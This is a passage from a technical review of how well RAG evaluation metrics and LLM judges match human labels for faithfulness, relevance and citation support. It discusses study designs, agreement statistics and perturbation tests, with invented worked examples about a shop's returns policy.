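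Two employees then graded every answer from 1 to 5. A factual, relevant answer with the right amount of detail got a 5, a factually incorrect one got a 2, and an off-topic one got a 1. Answers that wrongly claimed not to know got a 3, as did answers with small errors. The two employees' grades correlated at 0.85, which Brabant used to estimate the best result an automatic metric could achieve. The metrics came from Ragas, DeepEval, RAGChecker and Opik, another evaluation library. Brabant does not name the judge model used to compute them.

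The four scores with "faithfulness" or "hallucination" in their names correlated only weakly with the average grade. Brabant had expected this, because these metrics don't use the reference answer. RAGChecker's scores, which compare the answer with the reference, correlated most strongly, especially recall. METEOR, an old metric that mostly counts matching words, did surprisingly well.

The weak correlation between faithfulness and the overall grade is a problem for a team that uses faithfulness as a stand-in for quality. It also counts against the view that every score mainly reflects a general impression, because a faithfulness score that did so should have followed the overall grade. The correlation could also be weak because of noise. The unanswerable questions may have added some, since a reply that declines to answer has almost no claims to check.

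RAGChecker's claim recall is a retrieval metric that measures the share of the reference answer's claims that the retrieved passages support. It correlated surprisingly strongly with the grades, at about 0.7 (95% interval about 0.58 to 0.79, 96 questions). A more direct measure of retrieval, the share of the marked words that the retriever returned, correlated with the grades at only 0.35. Brabant thought it implausible that retrieval quality alone could produce a correlation of 0.7, and suggested that claim recall partly captures how easy the question is, or how easily a model can extract the answer from the passages.

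Claim recall may also be the better measure of retrieval. It gives a retriever credit for finding the same fact on a different page, which the word-based measure does not do because it identifies words by their position in the documents. Brabant's data are not enough to tell whether it is better, because they contain only one system's answers.

### Removing question difficulty

Brabant imagines a metric that measures only how easy a question is, regardless of the answer. Easy questions tend to get good answers, so this metric would correlate with human grades. But it would give every system the same scores, so it would be useless for choosing between them.

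Suppose the shop tests three versions of its system, A, B and C, on an easy, a medium and a hard question. One metric measures only how easy the question is, and another measures only how good an answer is compared with other answers to the same question. All the figures are invented.

| Question | Human grades (A, B, C) | Ease metric (A, B, C) | Quality metric (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5, 4, 3 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 |
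| Medium | 4, 3, 2 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 |
| Hard | 3, 2, 1 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 |

If a developer tests only version A, the ease metric correlates perfectly with the grades. The quality metric gives A the same 0.8 every time, so it appears unrelated to the grades. Pooling all nine answers doesn't help much, because both metrics then correlate with the grades at 0.71.

The solution is to calculate the correlation across systems separately for each question, then average the results:

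r(within) = (1/Q) × Σ corr(metric scores for question q, human grades for question q)

Here Q is the number of questions. The quality metric now scores 1.0. The ease metric gives the three versions identical scores on every question, so it has no within-question correlation and can't rank them. Question difficulty no longer affects the result because every comparison is between answers to the same question.

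According to the research Brabant reviews, this method distinguishes good metrics from bad ones better than correlating each system's average scores does. Brabant recommends including at least two systems, although people then have more answers to grade and the result depends partly on which systems the researchers choose.

With exactly two systems, the method checks whether the metric gives the higher score to the answer the human prefers. WikiEval used this design, as did Ru and colleagues. In Ru and colleagues' comparison, Ragas faithfulness correlated with overall preference at 0.08 and Ragas answer relevance at 0.10. RAGChecker's overall score reached 0.62, close to the 0.70 correlation between human annotators. Question difficulty can't explain these figures, so the weak link between faithfulness scores and overall quality is not just a product of Brabant's single-system design.

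### Detecting unfaithful replies

Predicting faithfulness errors is a fairer test of a faithfulness score. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics: The Mirage of Hallucination Detection* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared six types of metric on four datasets. Its evidence on agreement with labels comes from two of them, Begin and HaluEval. The study is known for its scale, with answers from 37 language models, but those answers cover only the other two datasets, for which the researchers had no human labels.

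HaluEval pairs each dataset's own answers with ones that ChatGPT wrote as hallucinations, so its labels record how an answer was made rather than what a reader found wrong with it. Begin is more relevant here because human annotators labelled each of its replies, which GPT-2, T5 and two other early models wrote in conversations based on a supplied text. Kulkarni and colleagues dropped the replies labelled "generic", leaving 10,356 labelled faithful or unfaithful across three subsets.

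The paper reports weighted F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels, weighted by how common each label is. The judge called "GPT-4" in the paper was gpt-4o-mini. Critic is a classifier trained on conversations, UniEval is a trained evaluator, and K-BERTScore measures how similar the reply is to the source text.

| Method | CMU subset | TopicalChat subset | Wizard of Wikipedia subset |
|---|---|---|---|
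| gpt-4o-mini | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Critic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| UniEval consistency | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.47 |
| K-BERTScore | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.47 |

UniEval and K-BERTScore scored well on the first two subsets because they labelled nearly every reply as a hallucination, and 83% and 82% of the replies were in fact unfaithful.

The same problem affects the scores of the better methods. Critic's weighted F1 of 0.77 on the CMU subset is hardly an improvement on flagging everything. On TopicalChat, gpt-4o-mini's 0.71 is lower than the 0.74 for flagging everything, but it is still a useful judge. The published counts imply that it caught about 62% of the unfaithful replies and passed about 91% of the faithful ones.

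Balanced accuracy avoids this by averaging those two percentages:

balanced accuracy = (share of unfaithful answers flagged + share of faithful answers passed) / 2

On this measure, gpt-4o-mini gets about 76% on TopicalChat and a metric that flags everything gets 50%.

### FaithJudge

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compared detectors by balanced accuracy on four collections of summaries with human labels. With GPT-4o as the judge, the Ragas prompt, which checks a list of claims, averaged 73.0%. Two other prompts, which had GPT-4o assess the whole summary at once, averaged 76.6% and 77.4%. Breaking the task into steps had helped GPT-3.5 in the original Ragas validation, but it doesn't seem to have helped the newer GPT-4o, although the prompts also differed in other ways.

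The hardest collection was FaithBench, in which ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, summarize 75 articles. No existing detector scored above 68.8% on it, partly because FaithBench selected articles on which detectors often disagreed.

Tamber and colleagues improved on this with a method called FaithJudge. Before the judge assesses a summary, it receives the other nine summaries of the same article and the errors that human annotators marked in them. With o3-mini-high as the judge, FaithJudge flagged 322 of the 396 summaries with clear errors and passed 176 of the 203 without any, for a balanced accuracy of 84.0%. On questions and answers from another dataset, RAGTruth, the method also raised balanced accuracy, from 81.6% to 85.4%.

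FaithJudge also ranked the ten models more accurately than an older leaderboard based on HHEM, a small trained detector. Of the 45 pairs of models, FaithJudge put six in the opposite order from the human labels, while the older leaderboard reversed 16.

The drawback is that somebody has to annotate other answers based on the same document. This is practical for a benchmark with a fixed set of articles. The shop could probably do it for its returns policy, which hundreds of customers ask about, but not for every page on its website.

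These labels cover only faithfulness. Tamber and colleagues describe overall quality as largely separate and point out that a system could avoid hallucinations by copying the whole article.

### GPT-5.1 and two human experts

One of the most favourable results comes from *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (Levy, Shlomov and Choshen, October 2026). Two experts scored the faithfulness of 50 answers from 0 to 1, and the study compared their scores with Ragas faithfulness scores, using GPT-5.1 as the judge.

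| Measure | Between the experts | Ragas and Expert 1 | Ragas and Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Kendall's τ | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.40 |

These are good results for a current judge. The answers were a fair test because the experts' scores varied widely and averaged 0.75 and 0.70, so there was no ceiling effect. If scores below 0.5 count as unfaithful, Ragas agreed with Expert 1 (kappa of 0.92) almost as well as Expert 2 did (0.93).

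The judge was less precise about smaller differences. Its score was within 0.1 of Expert 1's for 54% of the answers, compared with 80% for Expert 2. Kendall's τ was also only 0.46, whereas a Pearson correlation of 0.83 would correspond to a τ of about 0.62 if the scores followed a normal distribution. A few very unfaithful answers, which the judge and the experts all scored low, probably account for much of the Pearson correlation.

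With 50 answers, the 95% interval for the 0.83 is about 0.72 to 0.90. Levy and colleagues say the sample is too small to show whether Ragas can rank the 122 configurations in their main experiment. They also had two LLM annotators compare pairs of answers from 12 of the configurations, and the resulting ranking correlated with the Ragas ranking at −0.36. With only 12 configurations, that correlation is compatible with zero. They had also chosen pairs with very similar Ragas scores, and 79% of the verdicts were ties. The result suggests only that developers shouldn't trust small differences in faithfulness scores.

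More worryingly, the scores of two judges, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.7, correlated at only 0.44 on 220 other examples. If each judge correlated with the true faithfulness at 0.83 and their errors were independent, their scores would correlate at 0.83 × 0.83 = 0.69. Shared errors would raise that figure. So at least one of the judges probably did worse on these examples than GPT-5.1 did on the 50, perhaps because the answers were more alike.

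Answer length also affects the score. Levy and colleagues generated a concise and a detailed answer from the same context for each of 50 questions. Average faithfulness was 0.82 for the concise answers and 0.64 for the detailed ones. They attribute the gap to longer answers containing more claims. But faithfulness is the share of claims the judge accepts, so extra claims lower it only if the judge rejects them more often than the rest. Without human labels for these answers, we can't tell whether the longer ones contained a larger share of unsupported claims or the judge was too strict with them.

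### High agreement on mostly faithful statements

The validation of *ragR* also reports strong agreement with human judgments. Its developers asked 30 questions about each of three documents: an anatomy textbook, a policy brief on social media and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers, split them into 383 statements and judged whether the context supported each one. Two annotators judged the same statements independently.

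| Document | Agreement, judge and annotators | Kappa, judge and annotators | Agreement between annotators | Kappa between annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy textbook | 90.1% | 0.26 | 95.4% | 0.60 |
| Policy brief | 93.1% | −0.01 | 95.4% | 0.62 |
| *Alice* | 90.3% | 0.30 | 96.1% | 0.75 |

How can a judge agree with people 93% of the time and have a kappa of about zero? Like Krippendorff's alpha, kappa corrects the observed agreement, pₒ, for the agreement expected by chance, pₑ:

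κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

For the policy brief, about 96.5% of all verdicts were "supported". Two raters who gave that verdict at random 96.5% of the time would agree on 0.965² + 0.035² = 93.2% of statements. The judge and the annotators agreed on 93.1%, so kappa is about zero.

The developers prefer a coefficient called AC1, which has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement as 2 × 0.965 × 0.035 = 6.8%. This gives (0.931 − 0.068) / (1 − 0.068) = 0.93. They argue that the low kappas are expected when nearly all the statements are supported.

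That is only part of the explanation, because the two annotators judged the same lopsided set of statements and still reached kappas of 0.60 to 0.75. They mostly agreed on which statements were unsupported. GPT-4o-mini rarely flagged the same ones, and the figures imply almost no overlap for the policy brief. A judge that accepted every statement would have agreed with the annotators about 94% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4o-mini did.

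The judge's averages were more useful. Its mean faithfulness score was within about 0.03 of the human mean for the policy brief and *Alice*, and 0.08 below it for the anatomy textbook.

The retrieval results are better evidence for the judge, even though the agreement was lower. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the annotators in 81–88% of cases about whether a passage was useful. Useful and useless passages were both common, so high agreement was less likely by chance. Kappa was 0.59 to 0.72, compared with 0.89 to 0.93 between annotators.

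Answer relevance has had less testing. The *ragR* evaluation included too few irrelevant answers to learn much about it. *RAGXplain* (2025), which presents a tool for diagnosing RAG systems, compared its LLM judge's answer relevance scores with annotators' scores on customer-support questions and found a rank correlation of 0.65 and small differences between the scores.

### Full, partial and no support for a citation

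Most attribution checks treat support as either present or absent. In *A Comparative Analysis of Faithfulness Metrics and Humans in Citation Evaluation*, Zhang, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2024) tested whether metrics could also recognise partial support. Human assessors had labelled 12,681 statement-citation pairs, 6,616 as fully supported, 1,445 as partially supported and 4,620 as unsupported.

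In one example, a chatbot states that the most humid place in Australia is Macquarie Island, which lies in the Southern Ocean off the coast of Tasmania. The cited page confirms the humidity but does not give the island's location, so the assessor labeled the statement as partially supported. Three metrics gave it inconsistent scores.

Zhang and colleagues tested seven metrics, none of them an LLM judge. The best was AutoAIS, an entailment checker with 11 billion parameters, whose scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.60 with the labels. BARTScore, which measures how likely a language model is to generate the statement from the citation, came close with 0.59, but its rank correlation was only 0.28. The Pearson figures also depend on the researchers' arbitrary choice to code the three labels as equally spaced numbers.

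The best metrics distinguished full support from no support fairly well, but were poor at distinguishing partial support from either. A moderate correlation can hide this weakness, since only 11% of the pairs had partial support. The similarity metrics were better than the leading entailment checkers at picking the best citation from a pool of mostly irrelevant passages.

Newer judges may do better on the yes-or-no version of the task. Amani and colleagues' small LLM judges agreed with annotators 93% of the time. Fewer than half of the claims in their data were supported by the adjacent citation, so if the annotated sample had a similar mix, their 93% is much stronger evidence than the 93% for the *ragR* policy brief.

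### Errors that several metrics miss

Besides partial support, several metrics also missed additions of true information that the source doesn't contain, such as the shop's claim about the store manager. FaithBench's annotators called these additions benign. FaithJudge passed 50 of the 84 summaries whose most serious fault was benign, and when Tamber and colleagues gave it a separate "benign" category, it correctly put only 10 of them there. GPT-3.5 showed a similar weakness in an earlier experiment by Hu and colleagues, where an invented continuation barely lowered the faithfulness scores it gave.

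FaithJudge's 84.0% balanced accuracy excludes these cases and 67 others that the annotators found questionable. If the benign additions counted as errors, as the definition of faithfulness requires, balanced accuracy would fall to about 80%. The annotators also agreed less with one another on these cases, so some of the judge's mistakes may be matters of opinion.

Otherwise, the studies provide little evidence about shared blind spots. Kulkarni and colleagues measured how often two metrics were both right, but did not sort the metrics' mistakes by type. FaithBench is poorly suited to finding shared blind spots because it selected articles on which detectors disagreed. Detectors don't disagree about an error they all miss, so this method tends to exclude such errors. To find them, people would have to read a random sample of the answers that all the detectors had passed.

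### What combining metrics adds

If two metrics carry different information about faithfulness, a combination should predict human labels better than either does alone. Let a and b be the metrics' correlations with the labels, and c their correlation with each other. The best weighted sum of the two then has a correlation R with the labels, where

R² = (a² + b² − 2abc) / (1 − c²)

Suppose two metrics each correlate with the human labels at 0.60. If they correlate with each other at 0.90, combining them raises the correlation with the labels to only 0.62, but if they correlate with each other at 0.30, it rises to 0.74. A small gain can come from a weak second metric as well as from overlap. Adding an independent metric that correlates with the labels at 0.10 would raise the correlation from 0.60 to only 0.61.

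Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025), in *Faithfulness metric fusion*, combined word overlap, embedding similarity, exact matching, comparisons of graphs extracted from the texts, and scores from an LLM judge. They had human ratings for 100 answers in each domain, and trained a model on part of the data to weight the metrics. The judge was apparently the same Llama 3.1-8B that wrote the answers.

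| Task | Best single metric | Combined metric | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 0.815 | 0.820 | 0.005 |
| Long answers | 0.659 | 0.795 | 0.136 |
| Questions about conversations | 0.461 | 0.507 | 0.046 |
| Summaries of conversations | 0.578 | 0.581 | 0.003 |

The combined metric shows a large gain only for long answers, and that gain may be due to chance. The figures for the single metrics match those for the full sets of answers, while the combined metric's figures come from a held-out portion. If that portion contained 20 answers, the 95% interval around the combined metric's 0.795 would run from about 0.54 to 0.92, which includes the best single metric's 0.659. The weights are also hard to interpret, since the graph comparisons received 43% of the total weight for summaries, yet the combination gained almost nothing there.

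These results also do not show whether faithfulness and relevance scores carry different information, since every metric was meant to measure the same quality. That quality was closer to correctness than to faithfulness, because the raters mostly compared the answers with reference answers. A more direct test would check whether faithfulness and answer relevance scores together predict faithfulness labels better than the faithfulness score alone. If they did so by a wide margin, the faithfulness score would be missing something that the relevance score captures.

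Combining metrics without human labels worked less well. Kulkarni and colleagues used a form of factor analysis to merge five scores, including those from gpt-4o-mini and Critic. The merged metric had an average weighted F1 of 0.73, compared with 0.74 for gpt-4o-mini alone. It also flagged all but one reply in each of two Begin subsets. Factor analysis keeps what the scores have in common, so if several flag every reply, the merged metric may do the same.

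A majority vote among three judges provides some evidence that they share errors. With the FaithJudge method on FaithBench, Qwen-2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o had balanced accuracies of 73.2%, 77.5% and 79.5%. Their majority vote would reach about 86% if their errors were independent and each judge were equally accurate on faithful and unfaithful summaries. The actual vote reached 80.7%, which is only 1.2 points above GPT-4o alone and below o3-mini-high's 84.0%.

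### Why the results do not share a scale

The main results are as follows.

| Study | What people labelled | Data | Metric or judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brabant | Overall quality, 1–5 | 96 answers, one system | RAGChecker claim recall, judge not named | r about 0.7 |
| Ru and colleagues | Overall preference | Pairs of answers | Ragas faithfulness | r = 0.08 |
| Malin and colleagues | Match with a reference answer, 1–5 | Part of 100 long answers | Combined metric, including Llama 3.1-8B | r = 0.80 |
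| Kulkarni and colleagues | Faithful or unfaithful | 10,356 replies in conversations | gpt-4o-mini | Weighted F1 of 0.71–0.84 |
| Tamber and colleagues | Faithful or unfaithful | Summaries from four collections | GPT-4o with the Ragas prompt | Balanced accuracy of 73.0% |
| Tamber and colleagues | Faithful or unfaithful | 599 FaithBench summaries | o3-mini-high with annotated examples | Balanced accuracy of 84.0% |
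| Levy and colleagues | Faithfulness, 0–1 | 50 answers | GPT-5.1 with Ragas | r = 0.83 and 0.77 |
| *ragR* | Each statement supported or not | 383 statements | gpt-4o-mini | Agreement of 90–93%, kappa of −0.01 to 0.30 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Full, partial or no support | 12,681 citations | AutoAIS | r = 0.60 |

The numbers in the last column don't rank these studies, because they come from different measures. Guessing scores 50% on balanced accuracy but 0 on kappa and on correlation, so you can't tell from the numbers alone whether a balanced accuracy of 73.0% is better or worse than a correlation of 0.83 or a kappa of 0.30.

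The mix of faithful and unfaithful answers also affects each statistic differently. Suppose a judge always flags 80% of unfaithful answers and passes 90% of faithful ones. The shop tries it on two sets of 1,000 answers, a stress test with 500 unfaithful answers and a sample of ordinary traffic with 50.

| Statistic | 500 unfaithful answers | 50 unfaithful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.85 | 0.90 |
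| Balanced accuracy | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| AC1 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.70 | 0.45 |

The judge is equally good in both columns, but its raw agreement and AC1 are higher on ordinary traffic, and its kappa and correlation are lower. Only balanced accuracy stays the same, because it measures accuracy separately for faithful and unfaithful answers.

Even balanced accuracy doesn't measure what share of the answers the judge flags are unfaithful. In the stress test, the judge flags 450 answers, and 400 of them are unfaithful. In ordinary traffic, it flags 135, and only 40 are unfaithful, so the shop's returns clerk would find nothing wrong with about 70% of the answers sent for checking.

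## Does each score change only when its own fault is introduced?

Human labels show how often a score is right, but not what caused it. An answer with an invented claim may also be long, clumsy or based on poor passages, so a judge that reacts only to length could still flag it. To separate these possibilities, researchers can take one answer, introduce a single fault and score both versions. The question and nearly all of the text stay the same, so question difficulty can't explain a change in the scores. If faithfulness falls while answer relevance stays the same, the two scores respond to different things, however strongly they correlate across ordinary answers. Hu and colleagues used this method on summaries and found that factual errors lowered grammar scores.

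### What should change and what should not

Suppose the shop's customer asks only how long a buyer has to return opened software. The context contains the three returns rules, with the 14-day rule first. The model replies that buyers have 14 days and cites that rule. The table shows the scores that sound metrics should give after each of four faults is introduced.

| Fault | Faithfulness | Context relevance | Answer relevance | Attribution |
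|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/1 | 1/3 | High | 1/1 |
| Add, without a citation, that the store manager approves exceptions | **1/2** | 1/3 | Slightly lower* | 1/1* |
| Add the two shipping sentences to the context | 1/1 | **1/5** | High | 1/1 |
| Cite the receipt rule for the 14-day claim | 1/1 | 1/3 | High | **0/1** |
| Reply only that every return requires a receipt, and cite that rule | 1/1 | 1/3 | **Low** | 1/1 |

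Each fault should change the score in bold. The asterisks mark side effects that follow from the definitions. The invented claim about who approves exceptions also makes the answer slightly less relevant, because nobody asked about that. It would also lower the attribution score to 1/2 if the metric counted uncited claims as failures.

Some current metrics would give different scores from those in this table even with a perfect judge, because of how their developers define them. DeepEval's faithfulness score would stay at 1 after the invented claim is added. The version of Ragas context precision that uses the model's answer would fall from 1 to 1/3 in the last row, because the only useful passage would now be the third.

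Researchers also have to decide whether to let the model write a new answer after they introduce the fault. If they add the shipping sentences and keep the old answer, only context relevance should fall. If the model writes a new answer from the longer context, the extra text may make that answer less faithful, so a drop in the faithfulness score could be correct. Allowing a new answer therefore tests the whole system rather than just the metrics.

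### Increasing the amount of a fault

In *ConQRet*, Dhole, Shu and Agichtein (2024) introduced faults in graded amounts. Their benchmark contains human-written arguments for and against controversial proposals, such as universal health care, along with the web pages cited in them. GPT-4o was the main judge.

For context relevance, they replaced a growing share of the pages with random pages on other topics. They tried seven prompts, including one from TruLens that asks for a single relevance score, one that asks for several different scores in one reply, and one that also scores every page separately.

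| Irrelevant pages | TruLens prompt | Several scores in one reply | Page by page |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.914 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| 10% | 0.897 | 0.616 | 0.670 |
| 20% | 0.834 | 0.545 | 0.480 |
| 50% | 0.893 | 0.372 | 0.458 |
| 70% | 0.772 | 0.333 | 0.329 |
| 100% | 0.214 | 0.157 | 0.169 |

With the TruLens prompt, replacing half of the pages lowered the score by only 0.02. The score could detect a complete failure of retrieval but not a partial one. Scores from the other two prompts fell at every step, but none of the seven prompts gave that result with all four judge models. The other three judges were GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash.

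To test groundedness, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite 5 or 20 sentences of each argument to contradict the sources. Arguments averaged 32 sentences, so a score that measured the share of grounded sentences should have fallen to about 84% of its original value with 5 rewritten sentences and 38% with 20. The score fell from 0.86 to 0.55 and 0.19 with the TruLens prompt, and from 0.98 to 0.94 and 0.73 with the page-by-page prompt. Both scores fell, as they should have, but the same five false sentences lowered the TruLens score by 0.31 and the page-by-page score by only 0.04.

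Dhole and colleagues then introduced both faults together, using the page-by-page prompt with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash as judges. Adding 5 or 20 false sentences left context relevance unchanged, as it should. This is good evidence against halo, because the judge gave all the scores in a single reply. However, the test would have been harder if the prompt had listed groundedness before context relevance. It listed context relevance first, so the judge had probably written its relevance scores before it assessed how well the pages supported the argument.

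The results were worse when Dhole and colleagues added levels with 2 and 10 false sentences. The judges could not reliably distinguish the finer levels of either fault, and the researchers concluded that prompted judges do not assess groundedness reliably.

Because they replaced pages instead of adding them, they also removed some of the evidence for the argument, so a sound groundedness score should have fallen as well. A result in Guo's (2026) doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon*, is similarly ambiguous. On 500 examples from Natural Questions, Ragas faithfulness changed about as much when retrieval was altered as when generation was, which Guo treats as poor discriminant validity. But this does not prove that the metric is bad, because Ru and colleagues also found that faithfulness depends on retrieval, and a sound metric should change when the evidence for an answer disappears.

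Guo also proves that diagnosing a pipeline takes at least as many independent metrics as the pipeline has stages. A team with three scores meets this requirement only if the scores are independent.

Removing all the evidence raised DeepEval's faithfulness score in the biomedical study described earlier, when it should have lowered it. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* advises developers to read faithfulness alongside answer relevance. That helps little here, because a model can give a perfectly relevant answer from memory.

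### Sixteen versions of each question

Muller, Loison and colleagues (2024), in *GroUSE*, built a set of tests close to the ideal table. They wrote 16 versions of the documents and answer for each of nine questions, making 144 tests. Every test specifies acceptable values for all the scores that apply, including those that should not change. If an answer gains irrelevant information, its relevance should fall below 5 out of 5, but its completeness should stay at 5 and its faithfulness at 1. Only completeness should fall if the answer leaves out a relevant fact, and only faithfulness if it distorts a source. Muller and colleagues also count a wrong or missing citation as a faithfulness fault, whereas the shop's table assigns it to attribution.

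Seven of the 16 versions contain no fault. In one, the documents state something absurd and the answer repeats it, which tests whether the judge uses its own knowledge to mark the answer down.

| Judge | Pass rate, average of six scores | Pass rate, faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 96.2% | 95.5% |
| GPT-4 | 95.0% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 92.6% | 93.8% |
| GPT-4o | 85.5% | 92.4% |
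| Llama-3 70B | 79.2% | 73.6% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 71.2% | 68.1% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 52.8% | 38.2% |

The averages slightly overstate how well the judges did. GPT-4 got completeness right on 88.9% of the tests, so it got all six scores right on at most 88.9%. The corresponding limit for GPT-4o is 77.1%. The averages also don't distinguish between the mistakes of failing to lower the right score and lowering the wrong one.

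In one example, Ragas, with GPT-4 as the judge, gave a lower faithfulness score to an answer that should have lost points only for relevance. The answer, about the orbits of Pluto and Neptune, included extra facts that were supported but didn't help to answer the question. Human annotators considered every fact faithful, but Ragas gave the answer a faithfulness score of 0.75.

The evidence against Ragas' answer relevance metric is weaker. An answer about the Pantheon's dome contained only relevant facts but scored 0.72. Muller and colleagues counted this as a failure because it was more than 0.2 below the human value of 1, but even an ideal answer need not score close to 1 on this metric.

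### Small changes of meaning

Extra facts are fairly easy to see, but changing a single word can also make a claim unsupported. Chen and colleagues tested whether judges notice such changes, using two measures:

S = share of harmless edits after which the judge keeps its verdict

R = share of meaning-changing edits after which the judge changes its verdict

Neither S nor R limits the other. A judge that always returns the same verdict has S = 1 and R = 0, and a judge that changes its verdict after any edit has S = 0 and R = 1. Every other combination is possible too, depending on how often a judge responds to edits that change the meaning and to edits that don't. Ordinary reliability tests measure only S or something like it, so a judge can pass all of them and still ignore changes of meaning. Averaging S and R doesn't solve the problem, because both of those useless judges would get 0.5.

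The averages given earlier for the seven judges correspond to S = 0.945 and R = 0.319. R ranged from 0.093 for Llama 4 Scout to 0.561 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Most of the seven were small or inexpensive models, so larger ones may do better.

Chen and colleagues divided the meaning-changing edits into two groups. Scope edits widen what a claim covers, and strength edits make it more certain. Suppose the shop's policy said that the manager may approve exceptions for software. It would not support the scope edit "the manager may approve exceptions for any product" or the strength edit "the manager approves exceptions for software."

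The seven judges noticed 38.3% of scope edits and 26.2% of strength edits. Each judge noticed scope edits more often, though for one the gap was only 0.3 percentage points. They most often noticed stronger quantifiers, such as "all" instead of "some", and claims extended to a new field (44.5% each). They noticed the removal of a hedge such as "may" only 21.0% of the time.

The two groups overlap, however. Removing a condition counts as a strength edit, but the judges noticed it more often than they noticed two of the four types of scope edit. The division into scope and strength accounts for 40% of the variation between edit types, while a different grouping, devised after the results were known, accounts for 50%. The paper's abstract also reports that pressure to be accurate affects scope and strength in opposite directions, but the results section lists that experiment as not yet done.

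In *Understanding the gap in evaluation frameworks and metrics for RAG-based question-answering system* (August 2026), Mehta, Ojo and Curry compared several types of metric on eight kinds of edit. They used Llama-3.2-3B to alter reference answers, then selected 500 of the results and checked them by hand. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a metric scores a randomly chosen harmless edit above a randomly chosen harmful one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

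The type of metric mattered a great deal for negation and numbers:

- Word overlap failed on numbers, with an AUC of 0.111 for token F1, which measures the words that two answers share.
- Embedding similarity between whole answers also had an AUC of 0.111 on numbers. BERTScore, which compares embeddings word by word, did badly on negation, with 0.297 for its recall version and 0.381 for its precision version.
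- An LLM judge of whether the meaning was the same reached 0.695 on negation.
- Faithfulness was the best metric on numbers, at 0.854, but hardly better than guessing on negation, at 0.542.

An AUC well below 0.5 means the metric usually scores the harmful edit higher than the harmless one. This can happen because harmless edits often replace more words. For example, changing "within 14 days" to "within two weeks" keeps the meaning but replaces two words, whereas changing it to "within 15 days" replaces only one. The extreme AUCs for number edits may rest on few examples. There were only about 60 edits of each kind, and changing a number nearly always changes the meaning, which leaves few harmless edits to compare.

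Context precision and context recall stayed at 0.5 for most kinds of edit. The edits changed only the answers, and a retrieval score should not change when the retrieved passages are the same, so this result would count as a pass on the shop's table. Mehta and colleagues call it a failure and suggest excluding these metrics from evaluations.

### How agreement can hide a failed test

A judge can correlate well with a good reference and still fail tests of this kind. Muller and colleagues compared Mixtral 8x7B with Prometheus 2 8x7B, a version of Mixtral trained specifically for evaluation.

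| Judge | Rank correlation with GPT-4 on completeness | Completeness tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.43 | 61.1% |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | 0.62 | 25.0% |

Prometheus agreed better with GPT-4 than the other judge did but passed fewer than half as many tests. Rank correlation ignores the level of the scores, so a judge that gave every answer one mark less than GPT-4 would correlate with it perfectly and fail every test that requires a 5. The format may also explain part of the gap, because the developers trained Prometheus to give marks from 1 to 5, and some tests require it to recognise that a score does not apply.

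A judge can also agree with human labels while being insensitive to faults, if it can predict the labels without understanding the answers. The surface-only models that Chen and colleagues trained, described earlier, matched 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a set of chat answers. This was the models' best result on the four datasets of paired answers. Surface features were of little use on the fifth dataset, HelpSteer2, which contains single ratings.

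Controlling for length did not solve the problem. RewardBench, one of the four datasets, was designed to keep judges from succeeding by simply choosing the longer answer, but the shorter answer was correct in 59.7% of pairs.

Chen and colleagues recommend reporting how far people outperform a surface-only model on the same labels. If people match 80% of the labels and the surface-only model matches 67%, a judge that matches 70% has shown very little understanding. These datasets mostly record general preferences, so the figures may differ for faithfulness labels.

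### Mismatched answers and competing models

A score can also pass an experiment because the fault was enormous. When Krishnappa and colleagues paired Reddit questions with answers to other questions, nearly any sensible metric should have noticed. They compared this with a more practical task, distinguishing the answers of five open-weight models with 7 to 10 billion parameters. They measured both differences by Cohen's d:

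d = average difference in scores / standard deviation of the differences

A d of 0.8 or more conventionally counts as large. The three LLM judges were the same as before, and faithfulness again meant faithfulness to the Reddit discussion.

| Score | Real and mismatched answers | The two most different models |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | About 2 | Below 0.1 |
| BERTScore precision | About 0.8 | 0.63 |
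| LLM judges, relevance | 3.21–3.48 | 0.40–0.57 |
| LLM judges, faithfulness | 2.03–2.42 | 0.10–0.16 |

BERTScore's apparent advantage in separating the models came mostly from differences in answer length. Controlling for word count reduced its d from 0.63 to 0.09. The judges also rated longer answers as more relevant.

The differences between models may have been small because the models were about equally good. They were similar in size, and nobody had independently established which gave the best answers. The study does show that a d above 2 on mismatched answers is almost no evidence that a metric can identify the better of two competent systems.

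### When the edit is at fault

Artificial faults can be easier or harder to detect than natural ones. Dhole and colleagues used random pages from other topics, whereas a real retriever is more likely to return a related but wrong page, such as one giving the 30-day rule for unopened goods. Muller and colleagues concentrated on subtle errors and edge cases, and they acknowledge that their tests leave out answers of middling quality. A pass rate from either kind of test therefore doesn't predict how many faults a judge will catch in ordinary use.

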